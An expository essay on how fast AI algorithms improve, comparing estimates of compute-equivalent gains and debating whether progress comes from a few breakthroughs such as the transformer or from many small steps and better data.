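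In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues on economic grounds that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. If the final version would be very valuable, the slightly worse one is usually valuable too, so somebody will build it first. Christiano was writing about whether very powerful AI will arrive abruptly, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives that about a one-in-three chance.

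Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argues that nearly identical designs can give different results. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he says that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights won't necessarily perform 95% as well. For instance, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't slower versions of their first powered aeroplane. His main example from AI is AlphaGo, which contained little that was new but broke the trend in Go. Christiano replies that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before, so a well-funded team had a lot of room to improve them.

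This reply suggests a way to test the two views, since Christiano expects smooth progress mainly where many people are already trying hard. Machine translation was such a field in 2017, when Google already used neural networks in its translation service and Facebook was competing with it. As he would predict, a slightly worse system, ConvS2S, came out five weeks before the transformer. The transformer scored about two points higher, which was a good gain but not an astonishing one.

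The transformer's history also gives Hanson's view some support, because the transformer combined several smaller inventions from the previous three years. But when Christiano wrote that past AI applications had depended relatively little on key insights, Yudkowsky offered the transformer as a counterexample, with some justification. Parikh's network dispensed with recurrence in 2016 but changed little outside its own task, whereas the transformer added a few more pieces and spread to most of AI within five years.

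Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly measuring different things. Christiano's account fits the transformer's translation scores well, while Yudkowsky's fits what people eventually did with the design. Those later uses took years and a huge increase in training compute to appear, which left other companies plenty of time to copy the idea. So the transformer is good evidence that one design can matter enormously, but not that such designs produce sudden leaps in performance.

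### Why the count depends on who is counting

Morris counts four breakthroughs since 2012, while Lu and colleagues count three. Lu and colleagues treat large language models as a separate breakthrough, but Morris groups them with the transformer and adds human feedback and reasoning training. Neither list is wrong, because there is no agreed rule for when a new use of an old method becomes a new method.

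Breakthroughs are also hard to count when similar inventions share the credit. In May 2015, Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the inventors of the LSTM, and two colleagues published Highway Networks, which let information skip past layers through adjustable gates. That December, a team at Microsoft published residual networks, which did the same without the gates and were easier to train. Residual networks became more widely used, though Schmidhuber considers them a special case of Highway Networks. A historian could credit the breakthrough to either team, or decide that neither step was big enough to count.

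A numerical threshold is of limited use in identifying large advances. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. Human feedback therefore passes a tenfold test if the aim is to give answers people like, but the smaller model wasn't better at everything. The attention mechanism introduced in 2014 probably fails the test because it mainly helped with long sentences, yet the transformer could hardly have existed without it.

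Lists also change with hindsight. The six milestones in Edge include Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Few people would now put either among the main ancestors of language models. The list leaves out the LSTM and attention, though researchers had already published both. A list made in 2026 probably has similar gaps, especially for methods only a year or two old.

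## How are gains from better algorithms measured, and how fast are they?

Researchers can measure how much compute all algorithmic advances together have saved, without deciding which ones belong on a list. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method takes 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one takes 10²¹ FLOP, the gain is 3. A developer who switches but still uses 3 × 10²¹ FLOP gets a model that would have taken 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train with the old method.

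That last figure is the model's effective compute, which is its actual training compute multiplied by the gain. It combines the effects of bigger budgets and better methods in one number. Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and that each operation achieved about 25 times as much. Effective compute had therefore grown by a factor of about 7.5 million.

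This multiplication works only if a method cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes this but cites evidence against it. If a method cuts compute by a factor of 3 in a small training run and 30 in a large one, no single number describes its savings. Effective compute can also mislead when a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model looks very efficient because the count leaves out the compute that trained the large one. But a laboratory can't use that efficiency to get beyond its own best model, as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's 2026 review of the estimates.

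### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simplest way to estimate the trend is to pick a score and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, used AlexNet's score on an image recognition test, which was 79.1% if an answer counted as right when the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that score. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

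Five networks set new records along the way:

| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

None of these steps comes close to a factor of ten, so on this evidence the compute needed to train an image recognition network to the same accuracy fell by a factor of 44 in seven years without a breakthrough. But each network combined several ideas, and one of them may have produced a larger gain than the steps suggest. Batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that keeps the numbers passing between layers in a stable range, cut the compute needed to match another network of the time by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown couldn't get ShuffleNet to learn at all without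 it. They also couldn't work out how the savings from different techniques combine.

A more basic limitation is that the count starts with AlexNet, so it excludes AlexNet's own advance. When a method does something for the first time, there is no older model with the same score to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown think this is the main reason their approach underestimates progress. They suggest that an earlier game-playing method might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to play Go as well as AlphaGo. The fixed-score method therefore leaves out breakthroughs that first make something practical, which are arguably the most important kind.

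The result also depends on small choices. AlexNet got almost to its final score, 78.8%, after 62 of its 90 passes through the training pictures. If its inventors had stopped there, the gain would have been 30 instead of 44. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that choosing an easy or a difficult target score could change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but it may never reach a difficult one however long it trains.

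Progress was much faster in translation than in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer, which came about a year after Google's 2016 translation system, matched that system's performance with one-ninth of the compute.

### Fitting a curve to hundreds of models

Retraining old networks is laborious, so later researchers mostly worked with published results. For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and eight others collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 came with enough information to use. Each had a test result on one of three standard collections of text. The researchers started from a scaling law, an equation that other researchers had fitted to transformers:

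L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data.

To bring in better methods, the researchers supposed that each parameter and each piece of text becomes more useful every year, at a constant rate:

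N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. They put these "effective" quantities into the scaling law in place of N and D and looked for the best-fitting values of a and b. If b were 0.35, for example, text would double in usefulness about every two years, so a model from 2020 would need half as much text as a model from 2018 to reach the same loss. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so reductions in N and D multiply. If the parameters and the text needed for a given loss each halve every 16 months, the compute needed halves every 8 months.

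They tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling the estimates from different versions gave 7.5. The headline figure is about 8 months, or a gain of 2.8 times a year. The published paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or gains of between 64 and 1.5 times a year. The preprint had a much narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, so the result became less certain with further work.

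Projected over 2014 to 2023, the pooled trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Over the same years, the compute used for training grew about a million-fold. Growth in compute therefore accounts for about 20 doublings and better methods for about 14, so the researchers concluded that compute contributed more.

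They also estimated what the transformer contributed, by letting the equation give transformers a lower loss than other designs of the same size and date. The reduction was only 5.4%, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that an older design would have needed 9.6 times as much compute to match it. This is more than the preprint's figure of about 7, and it represents almost two years of progress at the average rate. It is just below the tenfold threshold for a breakthrough, although the 90% interval, from 4.3 to 34.5, spans that threshold.

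By this estimate, the transformer accounted for about 23% of the gains from better methods over nine years. This may be an underestimate. The researchers point out that the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute, and that tests on longer passages might favour it more.

The study also tested whether the rate of progress had changed. Progress looked clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but splitting the data at other years usually showed only a slight difference. The data were too sparse to reveal smaller changes, so the study is at most weak evidence that progress was accelerating.

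### Newer estimates

People want current models to do more than predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Few models had scores on all the benchmarks, but many had scores on several, so the researchers could compare the benchmarks' difficulty, much as a school could compare two exams if some pupils had sat both. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method.

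They then assumed that capability depends on compute as follows:

C = k log F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared the same methods and data. They found an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models of all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

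This estimate uses many models to track b but only twelve to find k, and the result depends heavily on k. With the first two generations of Llama, the result is 4 or 5 times a year, and with the third it is 20. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between 1 and 50. Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler regression, which gave 20. When they tracked the least compute that reached a fixed capability, the median was 10 and individual results ranged from 2 to 400.

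Tracking a fixed capability over short periods can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to about 244-million-fold (5¹²) in a year. More likely, OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

The same difficulty affects the highest of the well-known estimates. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied how fast the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. This "catch-up" can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leaders' outputs. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute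 needed fell by a factor of 16 a year for the median level, and a weighted average of the levels gave a factor of 57.

Two expensive models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, aren't responsible for most of the effect. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. Such models can exaggerate progress because when a company spends heavily to reach a score first, its competitors' ordinary efficiency looks like a sudden improvement in the field. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute.

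Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and used about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed falls about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so some of the compute has moved from training to use, which these estimates don't count. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. Results for different levels of the index range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which is a reason not to take any single figure literally. Scher's overall guess for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

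### When better laboratories make different choices

The statistical approach has a problem that more data wouldn't fix. The equation in the 2024 study wrongly assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction.

If the laboratories with the most data and compute also have the best methods, the estimate of progress will be too low. Their models do well for both reasons, but the equation includes only the size of the model and of its dataset, so the benefit of better methods shows up as an effect of size. That leaves less improvement to attribute to the passage of time.

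Conversely, a company with much better methods might beat its rivals using a modest amount of data and see no reason to collect more. Size would then seem to matter less than it does, and the estimate of progress would be too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

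The limited evidence on which case is correct suggests that the published estimate is too high. The exponent β, which determines how quickly more text reduces the loss, is around 0.37 in experiments that hold the methods fixed, but the 2024 study put it at around 0.04. Cutting the third term of the scaling law by 5% takes 15% more text with the higher exponent and 3.6 times as much with the lower one, so the lower exponent makes the same yearly improvement in loss look like a far larger saving. Whitfill tentatively concludes that the study overstates the growth rate about ninefold. If that applied to the whole estimate, methods would be improving by about 12% a year instead of by a factor of 2.8.

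Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's review. But Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the study itself attributes the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. A rate as low as 12% is also hard to reconcile with simpler comparisons. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b (2025) with about as much compute as GPT-3 (2020), but the newer model does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam. The review calculates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold gain each year.

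### How wide the range is

The intervals collected in Epoch AI's review range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold gains a year. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training. But laboratories publish so little about the compute they use for post-training that nobody can measure those gains well.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four earlier estimates and gets a much lower figure, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Half the weight goes to the cost of running models, because the paper is about how much work AI systems can do with a fixed supply of chips. For open models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, that cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year after adjusting for better hardware.

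| Source | What the estimate covers | Central estimate (times a year) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Many benchmarks, frontier models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Catching up with known capabilities | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | All training | 10 | 2–50 |
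| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates, weighted towards running costs | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

The estimates disagree partly because the rows cover different things. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, and estimates that include recent post-training should be higher than those that leave it out. But the ranges within single rows are nearly as wide as the differences between rows, so better definitions alone wouldn't resolve the dispute. A severalfold gain each year is a reasonable summary for recent language models, though any more precise figure would be a guess.

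The uncertainty matters for regulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments might restrain advanced AI, cites 3 to 60. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, three years of gains at 3 times a year would reduce that to about 4 × 10²⁴, which is still a large project. Gains of 60 times a year would reduce it to about 5 × 10²⁰, less than the largest training runs of a decade ago, and rules that apply only to large training runs would not cover the model.

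### What a yearly rate leaves out

Even an exact rate wouldn't show how often breakthroughs happen. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months for 8 years, the total gain is a factor of 4,096. Three inventions worth a factor of 16 each would produce that total, and all three would count as breakthroughs under the tenfold threshold. About 87 improvements of 10% would produce the same total without any breakthroughs.

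The shape of the published trends is also weak evidence of whether gains came steadily or in jumps. The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* has a constant rate of improvement built in, so it would produce a smooth curve even if the real gains had come in a few large jumps. The researchers warn that the equation can't reliably measure single inventions or progress over short periods.

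Averaging can also hide jumps, as it did in the logic-puzzle competitions that Grace studied. A single invention can look like years of steady progress if it saves more compute at larger scales, because its measured gain rises whenever laboratories train bigger models. Researchers have to test inventions separately to find out how many produced the trend. When Gundlach and colleagues did this, progress looked "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

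## Do the measured gains come from many inventions or from a few?

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a model or replace it with an older version, and measure how much worse the model gets. Gundlach and colleagues used ablations to look for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

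| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps the numbers passing through the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Decides how much to adjust each parameter at each step | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the numbers inside a layer | 1.17 |
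| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | less than 1.05 |

None of these changes even halves the compute needed, and together they save less than their separate gains suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, but multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, they measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain. They attribute the difference to how well the parts of a model suit each other. An old part may do worse in a modern model than in an old one, as a Model T engine probably would in a modern car, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part matters. The size of this effect is uncertain. For the four components, the fitted curves give 1.33, but single training runs give 2.7.

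For changes they couldn't test, Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: gains of about 2x for mixture-of-experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gives a total of about 76x, which is still nearly 300 times too small to account for the trend.

### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing gains could come from scale-dependent improvements, which save a larger proportion of the compute as training runs get bigger. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same web text. In both cases the loss followed a curve of this form:

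L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the loss, C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removes about 19% of the transformer's loss above 1.9 but only 14% of the LSTM's.

Because of this small difference, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. On the fitted curves, the gain is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, it would be about 77.

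The transformer with four older components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. So the changes since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale.

They identified one other scale-dependent change, which corrected a mistake about how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Later work found that Kaplan's team had erred because they tested small models, left some parameters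 out of the count, and used the same length of warm-up for every model.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how many times as much compute a developer would need under the old, mistaken rule. Their formula gives about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The correction may have taken two years because, as Byrnes (2026) points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the error hardly mattered until training runs were very large, and the experiments needed to reveal it were expensive.

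Gundlach and colleagues used these pieces to reconstruct the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level they use for notable models in 2023. The last column gives shares of the logarithm of the total because gains multiply.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
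| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, and only the transformer meets the tenfold threshold for a breakthrough. The 2024 study attributed about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, perhaps because its equation treated the transformer's advantage as fixed. Any later growth in that advantage would have been counted as new progress.

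The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Better data or many small inventions that nobody has tested could account for the difference.

### One set of models, two rates of progress

Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before and changes nothing else. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, its models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year. Compared with dense transformers, which don't divide their work among experts, the models remain twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both growth rates are correct, but only the second reflects the lack of new inventions.

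Byrnes gives a similar hypothetical example in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger models until 2025, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold. Measured against LSTMs, efficiency improves by about 39% a year (Byrnes writes 50%), even though developers add no new ideas after the switch.

This would explain why the trend looks so smooth. Compute budgets grew fairly steadily, so the gains from an old invention would have grown with them. It would also mean that a high rate of algorithmic progress is not evidence that the next breakthrough is close.

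A commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that the 2024 study made this mistake. Its data include many transformers from different years, some trained with similar amounts of compute. If the later ones were no better, the study should have found no progress. This is a good objection, but the commenter concedes that compute rose so closely with publication date that the data can't separate their effects well. Scale dependence could have inflated the published trend, but nobody has shown by how much.

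If Gundlach and colleagues are right, small developers have benefited much less than large ones from better algorithms. They estimate that the total gain over a decade might be only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would have given.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The results for 2023 depend on extrapolating the curves several orders of magnitude beyond anything the researchers trained.

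Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts that scale dependence probably explains much of his result. But he criticised the first version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". That version extrapolated to the compute levels of 2025, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*. Commentators still quote its larger totals, such as the 21,400-fold gain in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

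Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimate when it is extrapolated this far. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain in 2023 would range from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, but this is limited support for their dominance because the calculation holds all the other changes at 2.6.

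The LSTM may also have been poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. In their tests, two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at every size, and removing a standard safeguard against overfitting improved the results. But the big LSTM systems of the time were much deeper. Google's 2016 translation system had eight layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder, so a one-layer LSTM may be a poor guide to how the design performs at scale.

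Later work shows that recurrent networks could improve. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, gets a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues left xLSTM out because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer. That choice is reasonable for measuring what changed in 2017, but some of the transformer's 352-fold advantage might be due to a lack of work on improving recurrent networks.

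The short passages probably also helped the LSTM. Each was only 128 tokens long, and longer ones might have shown a bigger gap.

Mixture-of-experts could be another scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues assume it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates disagree, but if the higher one is right, mixture-of-experts is also a breakthrough by the tenfold standard.

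The study stops in 2023, so it excludes reasoning training and many recent changes to the transformer. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the ablations didn't cover, including an optimiser called Muon that may save a factor of 2 by itself. Gundlach replied that these matter but fall outside the period he was trying to explain. After the discussion, Byrnes raised his estimate of the gains from better learning methods since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, from a factor of 3–5 to about 10, which would make all those small steps together equal to one breakthrough.

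Scale dependence is also a poor explanation for more recent progress. Ho points out that capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 review without much growth in training compute. An old invention whose benefits increase only as compute grows can't explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### The case for many small steps

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, agree that the biggest advances depend on scale, but they give more credit to the smaller ones. They used published results to estimate the gains from seven inventions. The transformer saved the most, a factor of 20 to 50, followed by mixture-of-experts with 7 to 11. Rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they expected to help at any scale, each saved a factor of about 1.7.

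The estimate for the transformer is probably too high because it compares single transformers with a ConvS2S ensemble, which needed several times the compute of a single ConvS2S model.

They then trained GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) together cut the training needed by a factor of 3.5. This is almost the product of their separate gains, so improvements don't always overlap as much as they did in the ablations.

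In the larger model, the same package reduced the training needed by a factor of only 1.8, which counts against the idea that these gains are independent of scale. Sparse attention, by contrast, nearly doubled the training needed in the smaller model but made little difference in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run lasted 50,000 steps, while a full one takes about 600,000, so some of the changes may only speed up early training.

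Sanderson and colleagues conclude that progress would continue even if nobody could get more compute, because some improvements work at any scale. But the most valuable ones may be hard to find without more compute. Josephson, a co-author, argues in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

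The strongest evidence that the gains come from small steps is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024. Contestants try to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using eight graphics chips of the same type. They document every record, so outsiders can see where each gain came from. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI tools to classify the records and estimate how much compute each one needed. The contestants cut the compute by a factor of about 30 in total. Changes to the architecture contributed the most, and faster software contributed almost nothing beyond that.

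The contestants started from a recipe much like GPT-2's, so Gundlach spreads their 30-fold gain over 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6 times a year. But the contestants did the work in less than two years, which would make the gain more than fivefold a year. The true rate of invention is probably in between, since they took some methods from older papers and invented others, including Muon.

At the slower rate, the speedrun still implies a 6.8-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while Gundlach's ablations and scaling runs predict a 2.85-fold gain. He suspects both that contestants tuned their methods to the competition and that his earlier study missed some inventions. If it did, many small inventions matter more than that study suggests.

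The advantage of the speedrun methods doesn't appear to grow with model size. Their savings in a model with 1.5 billion parameters are about the same as in one with 124 million, or slightly smaller. The competition's founder has also said that some of the methods probably won't work at larger scales.

In the competition's second track, for a larger model, most of the improvement came in essentially one step, when contestants brought over methods that had already worked on the smaller model. Without the records from the first track, it would be easy to miscount that step as one big invention.

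### How much comes from better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Laboratories used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, pay experts to write questions and answers, and have models generate text for the tasks they care about. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. But Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on much more text, so some of the improvement comes from extra compute.

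In his review for Epoch AI, Ho calls this the best argument he knows for the importance of data. He is most impressed by distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, is a small model that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Gains like this help laboratories that are catching up more than they help the leading one.

Millidge argued mostly from experience and suggested testing his case by training old and new designs on old and new data. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published an experiment along these lines. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe (the model's design and training method) and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly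 easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At the largest budget, moving from 2019 data to 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han also measured both changes at once and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is well below the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give. The two kinds of improvement therefore seem to overlap a good deal, although a separate analysis at a smaller budget suggested that their effects on benchmark scores mostly add up.

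The experiment begins two years after the transformer appeared, so it can't show whether data mattered more than the transformer. But it supports the finding that changes to the recipe since then have saved little compute in small models. The data gains look gradual too. They came from wider collections of web pages, cleaner extraction of text, and classifiers that pick out the most useful pages. Together, these steps could have produced a more than tenfold gain without any one of them being a breakthrough.

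Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. They think it mainly made larger training runs usable, by keeping training stable and getting around limits on memory and communication between chips. A method that makes a huge training run possible may save no compute in a small one, where the problem it solves doesn't occur. This is a serious limitation of nearly all the evidence from small models, including the ablations. By the definition used here, a method could be a breakthrough because it makes something practical for the first time, even if its measured compute-equivalent gain is 1.

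The data gains might shrink at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from messier material. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. The benchmarks may also favour the newer data, because educational web pages resemble exam questions more than ordinary web pages do.

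Gundlach attributes part of the apparent gain to better use of data. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same small collection of text perhaps ten times over, and it would have learned more efficiently from a single pass through a larger collection. He guesses that better data quality alone saved a factor of 2 to 4.

Byrnes offers a rough breakdown that includes all these factors. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the fall might consist of the following:

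| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |

These are guesses that multiply to the right answer, so they aren't independent evidence of what happened. But they show that cost can fall 600-fold without a tenfold advance of any kind, even though someone who saw only the two prices might reasonably assume there had been at least one.

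### What laboratories find and don't publish

All this evidence comes from methods that outsiders can study, but people inside the laboratories describe more frequent discoveries. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Most are small, about 1.2x, some are about 2x, and "every once in a while" one is about 10x. He guessed that the rate of progress had reached about 4x a year.

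If that is right, breakthroughs by the tenfold standard are a normal part of laboratory work. But "every once in a while" could mean every year or every five years. If it means every three years, the tenfold gains would contribute a factor of 2.15 a year, and three or four 1.2-fold improvements a year would bring the total to about 4. Rival companies may also discover the same methods independently, so adding up their discoveries would overstate how many new ideas the field produces.

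Byrnes doubts the figure of 4. Over seven years it would compound to about 16,000. Even a cautious reading of Amodei's remarks implies at least 3,000, which is far more than Byrnes can account for with known changes to the transformer. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, for example, the share of their capacity it uses might fall from 60% to 40%. When engineers get it back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although it has only restored its earlier efficiency.

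Some evidence supports this suspicion. According to figures collected by a commenter, large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and about 40% in 2024, although engineers worked hard on efficiency throughout. But Amodei gave a rate for 2025 and didn't say it had applied for seven years. He also has access to results that Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, can't see.

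Amodei had a reason to emphasise how ordinary large gains are, because he was arguing that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its cheap model by following the usual trend rather than through a unique breakthrough. He may still be right, but outsiders would need to examine the tenfold gains to know whether they came from single inventions, bundles of smaller ones, or better data.

One old comparison shows how hard it is to tell from outside a lab what produced a gain. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models matched two families of open models from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning, using roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter who compared them found nothing in the published description that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes thinks the data could explain it, because DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. Better training settings or an unpublished method would explain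 it equally well.

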